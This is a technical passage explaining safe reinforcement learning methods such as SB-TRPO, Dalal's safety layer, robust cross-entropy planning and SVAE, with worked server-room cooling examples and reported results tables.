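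The Lagrangian method works poorly with a limit of zero. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because the agent behaves unsafely if it is too low and stays overcautious if it is too high. Another established method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), avoids the multiplier. It considers only small changes to the policy and picks the one with the most reward among those that meet the limit. If none does, it ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. With a limit of zero, it spends much of its time reducing cost and may learn a policy that is safe but achieves nothing.

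SB-TRPO relaxes that step. It computes the largest cost reduction possible with a small change to the policy, requires only a fixed fraction of it, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. The fraction in the main experiments is 0.75, so if the cost could fall by 4, the update has to lower it by about 3. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version still reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

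They trained each method for 20 million steps with a limit of zero. These are some of the results on a version of Point Goal with more hazards:

| Method | Episodes without any violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |

FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO, earned the most reward of the four methods and violated the constraint in two out of three episodes. CPO was the safest, but its reward was negative. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better, though about a third of its episodes still contained a violation. Its average cost of 18 would have counted as safe under the customary limit of 25, which is perhaps the best argument for reporting the share of episodes without a violation as well as the average cost.

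SB-TRPO did much better on easier tasks, with 99 per cent clean episodes when driving a car in a circle and nearly 100 per cent on the hopping task. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the estimates and partly to the sparse cost signal, which becomes sparser as the agent improves. They assume training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm, and they recommend additional safeguards once the policy is in use.

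## How can an agent predict a cost before it acts?

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has measured a violation, so it cannot prevent the first one. To prevent it, the agent must predict an action's cost before taking it. The agent can train a cost model on past measurements and use it to check each proposed action. Methods that do this differ mainly in how far ahead they predict and how they account for prediction errors.

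### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues designed a cost model for physical systems in which the agent can read the limited quantity at any time. The aisle temperature in a server room is an example. Let $\bar{c}(s)$ be the current reading in state s, and c(s,a) the reading one step after action a. The model is

$$c(s,a) \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s) \cdot a$$

The cost here is the temperature itself rather than the number of degrees above 26, so the limit is 27. The vector g(s) contains one slope for each part of the action, and the dot means multiplying each part by its slope and adding the results. A small neural network computes the slopes from the state, so slowing a fan can have a larger effect under heavy load than under light load. Within any one state, however, the prediction changes linearly with the action.

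Training requires only records of single steps, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The network minimises

$$\sum \left(\bar{c}(s') - \bar{c}(s) - g(s) \cdot a\right)^2$$

which is the squared difference between the recorded change in temperature and the change that the slopes predict. The records can come from any source. Many other methods for learning from logs need a mathematical description of the policy that produced them, which is rarely available when human operators and old software have run the plant for years.

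Suppose the room has two cooling units. Each part of the action sets how much to slow one unit's fans, from 1 (slow them as much as one step allows) to −1 (speed them up as much as one step allows). The aisle is at 26 °C and g is (3, 1), so slowing the first unit heats the aisle three times as much as slowing the second. The policy proposes (0.5, 0.5), and the model predicts

$$26 + 3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 28$$

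This is one degree too hot. The safety layer is a short calculation between the policy and the equipment, which finds the action closest to the proposal that meets the limit according to the model. With C as the limit, the solution is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\bar{c}(s) + g \cdot a - C}{g \cdot g}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g$$

Here λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes it afresh at every step from a prediction. In the example,

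$$\lambda = \frac{28 - 27}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.1, \qquad a^* = (0.5, 0.5) - 0.1 \times (3, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)$$

The corrected action gives a predicted temperature of exactly 27. It changes the first unit's setting three times as much as the second's, because the first unit has three times the effect. If the proposed action had already met the limit, λ would have been zero and the layer would not have changed it.

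The correction has a closed form that takes about three lines of code, but the cost has no closed form. The slopes of 3 and 1 are only estimates from past data. If the true slopes were 4 and 2, the corrected action would heat the aisle to 27.6 °C, and the agent could not detect the error from the calculation.

Dalal and colleagues also tried a more flexible network that takes the state and action together as input. It could also be used to correct actions, but there was no longer a formula for the correction, so the agent had to search for a safe action at every decision. The search was slow and numerically unstable, and could settle on a poor solution.

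The closest safe action is not always the best one. In the example, (0, 1) also has a predicted temperature of 27, and it slows the fans by a total of 1 instead of 0.6. The policy has to learn to propose such actions itself. This happened to some extent in the experiments, where the layer intervened less often as training went on.

### Four tasks without a violation

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that follows a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the others, it fires a spaceship's engines to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Leaving the cube or touching a wall is a violation and ends the episode.

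For each task, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the slopes on them. They then trained DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with the safety layer in place, using ten random seeds. They ran an evaluation episode after each training episode, and none ended in a violation for any seed on any task.

For comparison, they trained DDPG with a reward penalty for coming close to a boundary, and tried six widths for the penalised zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in violations, and the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. The layer also made learning faster. In the spaceship tasks, the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the target, and agents without the layer often hit a wall first. Only agents with the layer learned these tasks.

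The result is impressive, but several features of the tests made it easier to achieve, including a safety margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer was set to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9. In the spaceship corridor, which was 1 unit wide, the layer began to act 0.05 from each wall. The ship needs this room because its inertia can prevent it from stopping within one step. The cost model also has no constant term, so it predicts no change when the action is zero. This is correct for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but wrong for a drifting ship or an aisle that warms up because the servers have become busier. A cautious operator might therefore give the layer a limit of 26.5 °C instead of 27 °C.

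Slack helps only if the danger develops over a few steps. Dalal and colleagues restrict the method to systems in which changing one or a few actions is enough to stay safe. A cooling plant that draws on a tank of chilled water may not qualify. The room could stay within the limit at every step until the tank runs out, and by then no fan speed would keep it cool.

The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction. Suppose a second aisle is at 26.5 °C with slopes of (1, 3). The proposed action of (0.5, 0.5) would heat it to 28.5, giving a multiplier of 0.15. The layer applies only the correction with the largest multiplier, so it changes the action to (0.35, 0.05). This keeps the second aisle at 27 but leaves the first at 27.1. The closest action that satisfies both limits is about (0.31, 0.06), and finding it requires a more general solver. Dalal and colleagues suggest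 testing every combination of limits when there are only a few, or combining several limits into one, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

The count of zero violations excludes pre-training. Each of the 1,000 random episodes ended at a time limit or a violation, so an agent could have violated the constraint up to 1,000 times per task before the count began. Dalal and colleagues compare these endings to a plant's backup controller taking over at a warning threshold, and regard the data as within operating limits. That is reasonable if the threshold is conservative and the backup works. If crossing the threshold is itself the harm, the method has only moved the violations to pre-training.

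Safer data may also be less useful. When the researchers repeated a single random action throughout each pre-training episode, the slopes fitted the data better but the safety layer performed worse. Accuracy on past records is a poor predictor of how well the layer will work. Real logs often lack variety in the same way, as Luo and colleagues found with the records of their old cooling controller.

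### An independent test with costs of 0 and 1

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, tested the safety layer on six other simulated tasks using their toolkit, SafeRL-Kit. The cost was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. They wanted a safe final policy and accepted violations during training, but recorded how often these occurred. The table gives the percentage of training steps that incurred a cost, averaged over five seeds.

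| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Lagrangian | Unrolling safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 20.0 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Drone on a circular path | 42.2 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Navigation among hazards | 12.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Driving in traffic | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

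The safety layer worked well on the speed limit and roughly halved violations in navigation, but it made little or no difference to the pole, the drone and the robot arm. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak results on errors in the linear approximation and on the layer's limit of one step ahead.

The form of the cost probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier result. Dalal and colleagues' agents could measure their distance to a wall. A cost of 0 or 1 stays at 0 until the agent is in violation, and a small change in the action usually doesn't change it. The slopes are therefore close to zero just before the boundary, where the agent most needs them. The layer seems to suit plants where the distance to the limit can be measured, but not those where only violations are recorded.

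The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' method, which corrects actions using a cost critic. They train the policy with a fixed penalty on predicted future cost. Before the agent acts, the method makes up to 20 small adjustments to the proposed action to bring the critic's prediction down to 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 100 steps ahead still adds about 0.37 to that prediction, so the agent can start correcting its actions long before the violation. The adjustments reduce the maximum control rate from 2,000 decisions a second to 400, which is still far more than a cooling plant needs. Even so, between 0.6 and 5.4 per cent of training steps were unsafe, because the critic had to learn from violations.

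### Planning around predicted violations

An agent can also predict costs by simulating several steps before it takes the first. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state and a learned classifier to predict whether that state violates a constraint.

The dynamics model consists of four or five neural networks, each trained on 80 per cent of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so their disagreement measures uncertainty. The classifier combines hundreds of small decision trees. Violations are rare in the records, so a classifier that labelled every state safe would usually be right but useless for planning. The researchers therefore store safe and unsafe states separately and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data.

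At each step, the agent plans as follows.

1. It draws 500 random sequences of eight actions.
2. It simulates every sequence with each network and classifies the predicted states. If any network predicts a violation, it treats the sequence as unsafe.
3. It keeps the 12 safe sequences with the highest predicted reward. If no sequence is safe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It draws 500 new sequences similar to those it kept, and repeats the process for up to eight rounds.
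5. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

The cross-entropy method repeatedly samples action sequences and narrows the range it samples from. The robust version rejects a sequence if even one network predicts too high a cost. With four networks, choosing a single action can take 128,000 predictions of the next state.

The researchers compared this planner with two others that used the same learned models but subtracted a penalty for predicted violations from the reward. The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

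| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Because the models were the same, the improvement must come from how the planner used them. Near a hazard, most of the highest-scoring sequences may be unsafe despite the penalty. The ordinary cross-entropy method averages them all, so its next set of samples moves towards the hazard. The robust version discards the unsafe ones before averaging.

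Planning with learned models also takes much less data. On Point Goal 1, the agent learned the task from 5,000 steps of random actions and about 5,000 steps of actions it chose itself, while a Lagrangian method needed 4 million steps. At one decision every five minutes, the agent's 10,000 steps would take about five weeks, and 4 million would take about 38 years.

The classifier still needs examples of violations, so the researchers recommend training in a simulator, or on records of past accidents, before using a real robot. They also gave the agent the relative positions of nearby objects instead of simulated lidar readings, because positions make the dynamics easier to learn. A robot with only a camera would first have to work out those positions.

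### Overestimating the chance of failure

A policy tends to drift towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, especially those that rarely appear in the records. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counter this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* by training the critic to overestimate cost. The agent receives a cost of 1 when it fails, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure.

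They add a term to the critic's usual training loss. This term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the records. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the records, the two effects cancel out. In a simple table with one entry per state-action pair, minimising this loss gives

$$Q = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

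where y is the usual target, α is the weight of the extra term, π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and β is the action's share of the recorded steps from that state. Suppose y is 0.2 and α is 0.1. If the policy chooses the action 60 per cent of the time but it makes up only 20 per cent of the records, the estimate rises to 0.4. If the policy chooses it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 0.15. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average across the policy's own choices, but it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

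Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy, keeps those whose estimated risk is below a threshold, and takes the one with the lowest estimate. If none passes, it still takes the least risky action it drew, so the critic can never stop the agent altogether. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1 - \gamma)(\chi - \hat{V})$$

where χ is the permitted probability of failure, $\hat{V}$ is the average failure rate in the previous epoch, and γ is the discount factor. If χ is 0.1, the agent failed in 4 per cent of recent episodes and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0006. If the recent failure rate exceeds 10 per cent, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can then pass, and the agent always takes the least risky action available.

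Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability after every policy update. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on the size of each update, the bound, which holds with high probability, is about

$$\chi + e - 100\,\Delta + 1400\,m$$

Here e is the sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the risk. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, and m is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. The factor multiplying m is large because it grows with the inverse square of 1 − γ. Since the bound is on a probability, it is useful only if it is below 1. Unless the overestimation offsets the last term, this requires m to be below about 0.0007.

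The method works better in practice than this suggests. In five simulated robot domains, covering navigation, manipulation and walking, it cut the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not claim to eliminate failures, since the agent learns only from a failure signal.

### Guarantees that take the cost as known

Three recent methods guarantee safety from the first episode, with high probability. Each learns a dynamics model with bounds on its error and starts from at least one policy known to be safe. The guarantee is that the policy's expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode, but the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

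*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) accepts a policy only if it would meet the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that fits the data. The agent first explores where its model is most uncertain, which lets it confirm that more policies are safe, and later pursues reward. The paper proves that, after a finite number of episodes, the agent comes close to the best policy it can safely reach. It assumes, "without loss of generality", that the cost function is known, so the agent learns only the dynamics.

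As and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright without rotating it too fast. The cost is given by an explicit formula, max(|ω| − 6, 0), where ω is the speed of rotation. Over ten episodes, the agent incurred no cost, while a version that ignored the uncertainty in its model did. For navigation from camera images, they used neural networks, which the proof does not cover, and gave every agent 200,000 steps of experience without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, their method had far fewer violations than the alternatives.

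Checking every plausible version of the dynamics is usually impossible, so practical versions of such methods rely on approximations. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw a finite number of random versions and require the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit under each one. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth, and the stricter limit allows for the remaining difference. They prove that every episode's policy is then safe, again with a cost function that is given in advance. The number of samples needed is roughly

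$$M \approx \ln(1/\delta)\, e^{kd}$$

where d is the number of state variables, δ is the accepted chance that no sample is close enough, and k depends on how complex the dynamics are and how close the sample has to be. If k is 3.5 and δ is 0.05, two state variables require about 3,300 samples and four require 3.6 million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their pendulum and cart-pole tests, and the agent stayed within its limits. The theoretical number is evidently very cautious, but a test with 30 samples does not have the full protection of the proof.

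The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* has a conservative backup policy and decides at each step whether to use it. It adds the cost recorded so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the total exceeds the budget, it switches to the backup immediately. For example, ignoring discounting, an agent with a budget of 25 and a recorded cost of 12 takes the proposed action if the estimate is 10, but uses the backup if it is 14. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty in the dynamics, which shrinks as the agent gathers data, so the agent relies on the backup less over time.

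The researchers prove that this keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, and that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, the agent met the cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of its backup policy. The main proof again assumes a known cost function, but the version they ran learns the cost and reward functions as well as the dynamics. It estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks. This worked well in their tests but does not provide the error bounds that the proof requires.

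Whether a known cost function is a serious restriction depends on what the agent can observe. In the server room, the temperature is part of the state, so an agent that has learned to predict the next temperature can also calculate the cost, which is the number of degrees above 26. The same is true of the pendulum, whose speed is part of the state. A tomato-picking robot, however, may have no sensor reading that a formula could convert into damage to the fruit. It needs a cost model as well as a dynamics model, and the errors of the two add up. Suppose a known formula, applied to the range of predicted next states, gives a cost between 0.4 and 0.8, which is within a limit of 1. If the agent had instead learned the formula from data, with an error of up to 0.3, the cost could be as high as 1.1, and the agent could no longer rule out a violation.

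## How much harm must be observed before unsafe actions are known?

The cost models and critics described so far learn from recorded violations, including those from random pre-training episodes. For a simple problem, one can calculate how many violations an agent needs to identify the unsafe actions. For harder problems, theorists have proved upper and lower bounds.

### One damaging event for each unsafe action

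Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, begin with an agent that repeatedly faces the same situation and picks one of several actions. After each action, it receives a damage signal of 1 if the action did damage and 0 if it didn't. Each action has a fixed probability μ of doing damage, unknown to the agent, and is unsafe if μ is above zero. The agent drops an action for good the first time it does damage. This rule never removes a safe action, and it eventually removes every unsafe action that the agent keeps trying.

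Exposure counts every try of an unsafe action, including the harmless ones. Let m be the average number of times the agent tries an unsafe action before dropping it, including the last time. The first try always counts. With probability 1 − μ it does no damage, which leaves the agent exactly where it started, with m more tries to come on average. Therefore

$$m = 1 + (1-\mu)\,m, \quad \text{which gives} \quad m = \frac{1}{\mu}$$

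Adding this up over the unsafe actions gives the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le \sum_{\text{unsafe } a} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

It holds however long the agent runs and in whatever order it tries the actions.

Suppose three actions are unsafe, with μ equal to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The agent tries them 2, 10 and 100 times on average, which makes 112 unsafe tries. Only three of these do damage, because the agent stops trying an action once it does damage. If the rarest risk were 0.001, the average number of unsafe tries would rise to 1,012, but still only three would do damage. Unsafe actions that rarely do damage therefore take longer to find, but finding them does no more harm. Whether three damaging events are acceptable depends on how bad each one is. An aisle that is too warm for five minutes is a nuisance, while a burst pipe may shut down the plant.

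### What a clean record proves

Until an action does damage, the agent has only a clean record to judge it by. The probability of n clean tries in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest risk that is still consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

$$(1-\mu)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \mu = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean tries, the upper bound is about 0.003, which doesn't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. An action with that risk has a 37 per cent chance of producing 1,000 clean tries. Ruling it out takes about 3,000 clean tries, or ten days at one decision every five minutes. Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about 3 million, or more than 28 years at the same rate. The bound of 0.003 is still far tighter than the one Hoeffding's inequality gives after 1,000 clean tries, which is about 0.04 because the inequality doesn't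 use the fact that every reading was zero.

Rare failures take many trials to observe. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) puts the failure rate of a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, at about 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 trials on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000. The chance of seeing even one in 50 trials is below 2 per cent. The paper uses importance sampling, which tests difficult scenarios more often than they normally occur and gives each result less weight to compensate. If a scenario appears ten times as often in the tests as in normal use, a failure in it counts as a tenth of a failure. This saves many trials, but testers must know roughly which scenarios are dangerous and be able to set them up.

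### When some damage is acceptable

If every action carries some risk, an agent that drops each action the first time it causes damage will eventually drop them all. Suppose instead that the plant's operators accept damage on up to 10 per cent of tries. One damaging event is then little evidence that an action is unsafe, and the agent has to estimate how often the action causes damage.

Castellano and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares two explanations of an action's record, one in which the risk is at the limit of 0.1 and one in which it is at a clearly acceptable level, say 0.05. After each try, the agent adds to the action's score the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of what it saw:

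$$\text{damage: } \ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} = 0.693 \qquad \text{no damage: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = -0.054$$

The agent drops an action when the action's score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the accepted chance of discarding a clearly acceptable action. With α = 0.05, the threshold is about 3, which five damaging events in a row are enough to reach. About 13 clean tries cancel out one damaging event.

If an action's true risk is just above 0.1, its score rises by only about 0.0207 per try on average. The agent therefore needs at least 145 tries on average to drop it, and about 15 of them do damage. The stricter rule drops the same action after ten tries and one damaging event. Identifying an unsafe action causes much more harm when some damage is tolerated, because the agent has to distinguish it from acceptable actions that also do damage occasionally.

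Widening the gap between the two risk levels speeds up the test. Raising the clearly acceptable level from 0.05 to 0.08 would narrow the gap and increase the number of tries from 145 to about 1,180. But a wide gap leaves more actions without a guarantee. In the example, the test may discard an action with a risk of 0.07 more than 5 per cent of the time, although that risk is within the limit. Raising α also speeds up the test, but it leads to more discarded safe actions, which the agent never tries again. Castellano and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulation of 1,000 actions whose risks ranged from 0 to 0.2. Losing one safe action in 20 hardly matters there, but it could matter a lot in a plant with only a few useful settings.

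### Damage that comes later

In a sequence of decisions, the action to avoid may come before the one that causes the damage. In the cooling plant with a tank of chilled water, the mistake is using up the water rather than choosing the wrong fan speed afterwards.

The barrier-learning algorithm of Castellano and colleagues traces damage back to such decisions. It keeps a table with an entry B(s,a) for every state-action pair. An entry of 0 means that the pair is presumed safe, and −∞ means that it is unsafe. All entries start at 0. After each step, with damage signal D and next state s′, the agent updates one entry:

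$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \ln(1-D) + \max_{a'} B(s',a')$$

If the step did damage, ln(1 − D) is −∞ and the agent marks the state-action pair as unsafe. Otherwise, this term is 0, and the agent marks the pair only if it has already marked every action in the next state.

Suppose the plant has two fan speeds, and both overheat the room when the tank is empty. After the first overheating, the agent marks one speed as unsafe in that state, and after the second it marks the other. The next time it uses the last of the water, it marks that action too, although the step itself did no damage. By then the tank is empty again, so in a live plant the agent will probably overheat the room a third time. The same rule then marks earlier decisions after which avoiding an empty tank could no longer be guaranteed.

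Exposure now counts every step at which the agent takes an action after which no later choice can exclude damage. Castellano and colleagues prove that its expected total is finite. Their bound applies to an agent that can query any pair it likes, as with the generative model described earlier. For S states and A actions, it is

$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{SA}\right)$$

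where L is the lag, roughly the longest delay before damage can show, and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. (They replace the sum with ln(SA + 1), which is slightly too small.) With 100 pairs, a lag of 3 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is about 41,500 queries. Castellano and colleagues call it loose, and it allows for far more exposure than most problems of this size would need. Finding a nearly optimal policy is harder still. The standard bound for that grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), which is a million when the discount factor γ is 0.99, and with the inverse square of the permitted error. Barrier learning avoids both factors because it only has to establish whether damage is possible.

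One test of the algorithm used a simulated robot that moves at constant speed around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing positions, headings and steering angles into a grid gave 28,224 state-action pairs, and the robot learned the barrier over two million episodes. In a second phase, it learned to reach a goal using only actions it presumed safe. It succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage of this phase, while a standard learner without the barrier succeeded in only 49 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. This comparison leaves out the crashes in the first phase. There may have been thousands, because each crash normally marks a new pair as unsafe.

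### Ruling out actions by their average cost

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar backward reasoning to a limit on the mean cost at each step. It defines an action as safe if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has at least one safe action. Applying this definition backward from the last step of an episode gives the safe subgraph, a network of states and actions within which the agent can always meet the limit until the end. The agent has to learn this subgraph from the data it collects.

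Their algorithm, Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE), does the following before each episode.

1. It computes an optimistic estimate of every mean cost.
2. Working backwards, it keeps an action if this estimate is within the limit and every next state it has seen the action lead to still has a kept action.
3. Among the kept actions, it plans for the highest plausible reward, with a smaller allowance for uncertainty where rewards have varied little.

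With high probability, SVAE keeps every safe action. It needs no safe starting set and assumes only that some safe policy exists. Like OptCMDP, it takes unsafe actions until the data rule them out.

SVAE relies on observed variance for rewards but not for costs. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 1 on each try, and otherwise incurs none. It has about a 50% chance of showing no cost in 69 tries. If that happens, its observed variance is zero, and an agent that treated that as certainty could conclude that the action was safe.

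Zuo and colleagues use a number κ to measure how hard it is to rule out an unsafe action. If the action's own mean cost exceeds the limit by Δ, then κ = 1/Δ², because halving the excess quadruples the number of readings needed to detect it. If the action is unsafe because it can lead to a later state with no safe action, κ is the sum of the κ values of all the actions in that state, divided by the probability of reaching it. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.05 to a state where both available actions have mean costs 0.2 above the limit. Each of those has a κ of 25, so the first action has a κ of (25 + 25)/0.05 = 1,000.

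They tested this example and several variants over 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs of each. The table gives averages for four of them.

| Chance of reaching the bad state | Excess cost there | Times the agent took the unsafe first action | Visits to the bad state | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 117 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 932 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 127 | 26 | 7.8 |
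| 0.20 | 0.1 | 1,057 | 214 | 21.4 |

When the bad state was eight times rarer, exposure rose about eightfold and the total violation didn't change, as in the simple case with the damage signal. Reducing the excess from 0.3 to 0.1 nearly tripled the total violation. Each visit did less harm, but the agent needed about eight times as many visits to detect the excess.

Tracing costs backwards greatly reduced the violation in another test, where the bad state came three steps after the first decision. Once SVAE had ruled out both actions in that state, it never entered the branch again. A version that evaluated each action only by its own cost entered the branch about 9,900 more times and accumulated a violation of 1,994, compared with 12 for SVAE.

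### What no algorithm can avoid

Zuo and colleagues prove that with high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, SVAE's total violation over K episodes of H steps is at most

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$$

This bound also applies to violation without cancellation. If every cost above the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the first term becomes SAH/Δ, and the total almost stops growing with K. The bound is loose early in learning. For the server room with 20 load levels, 5 fan speeds and ten steps, the second term alone is 200,000, which is more violation than the agent could accumulate in its first 20,000 episodes even if it broke the limit at every step.

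The corresponding bound on regret is

$$\sqrt{SAH\,\min(V,\,Kv)} + S\sqrt{AH^3\,\min(K,\,\mathcal{C})} + S^2AH^2$$

Here v is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy, and V is the variance the agent encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. 𝒞 is the sum of κ over unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach. The first term comes from learning which safe actions earn the most reward, and it disappears if safe policies have predictable rewards. The second comes from ruling out unsafe actions, and it stops growing once the number of episodes exceeds 𝒞.

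Could a cleverer algorithm avoid that second price? Zuo and colleagues prove that none can avoid it on every problem. They construct states in which one action is safe and all the others cost 1 and lead to a lower reward. Nothing distinguishes the safe action beforehand. With five actions, a learner that visits such a state often enough makes at least two unsafe tries there on average before it finds the safe one. Their lower bound on expected regret has the form

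$$\sqrt{SAHKv} + \sqrt{SAH\,\min(K,\,\mathcal{C})}$$

so an algorithm can lose reward to the search for safe actions even when v is zero. The second term is smaller than its counterpart in the upper bound by a factor of H√S, or about 45 in the server room, which leaves open how much better than SVAE an algorithm could do.

A separate result gives a direct lower bound on how many times an unsafe action must be taken. It applies to any rule that discards the action with probability at least 1 − δ when it is unsafe, but with probability at most δ after a small change in one cost makes it safe. On a family of tree-shaped problems, any such rule must take the unsafe action at least (κ/32) ln(1/(2δ)) times on average, which is about 72 times for κ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

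SVAE can also keep violating the limit for a long time. In a simulated navigation task of 10,000 episodes, its expected violation per episode fell from 0.38 over the first 500 episodes to 0.05 over the last 500. To get these results, Zuo and colleagues shrank the theoretical cost margins to 30 per cent of their size and the allowances for uncertain rewards to 0.03 per cent. The proofs don't cover these smaller values, so the experiments are better evidence for the general approach than for the guarantee.

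### A safer policy has less to learn from

In a table, a state-action pair marked unsafe stays marked, which is why exposure to harm can stop growing. In a neural network, training on new data also changes the estimates for old situations. An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops collecting examples of it, and may then forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, kept returning to catastrophic states in simple problems for as long as it went on learning. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a similar result in an agent that had mastered the video game Pong, whose probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. In agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes, the catastrophe rate fell only when the researchers switched learning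 off.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, identify the same scarcity as a general obstacle to safe reinforcement learning. If violations fall from one step in 20 to one in 2,000, a training batch of 256 recent steps contains 0.13 violations on average instead of 13, so most batches contain none. They address this with a signal that grows with the size of a violation and passes the risk back to the states that led to it. This extracts more information from each violation, but the signal's exact form is still zero for an episode without violations.

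Another remedy is to store failures separately, as the robust cross-entropy planner does for its classifier. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fail within the next half second. They draw a fixed share of every training batch from the stored failures, so the critic still trains on old failures after new ones become rare. When they added noise to the robot's actions or pushed it, their method kept it going more often than the alternatives did. The ablation study varies how far ahead the critic predicts, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stored failures. The stored failures also come from old policies, and a better policy may fail in ways they don't include.

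Rare violations can also distort a Lagrange multiplier. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 95 per cent of episodes. If the limit on average cost is 25, the other 5 per cent can each have a cost of 500 without exceeding it. If the agent measures its cost over batches of 20 episodes, about 36 per cent of the batches contain no high-cost episode. The multiplier then falls, although the policy is no safer.

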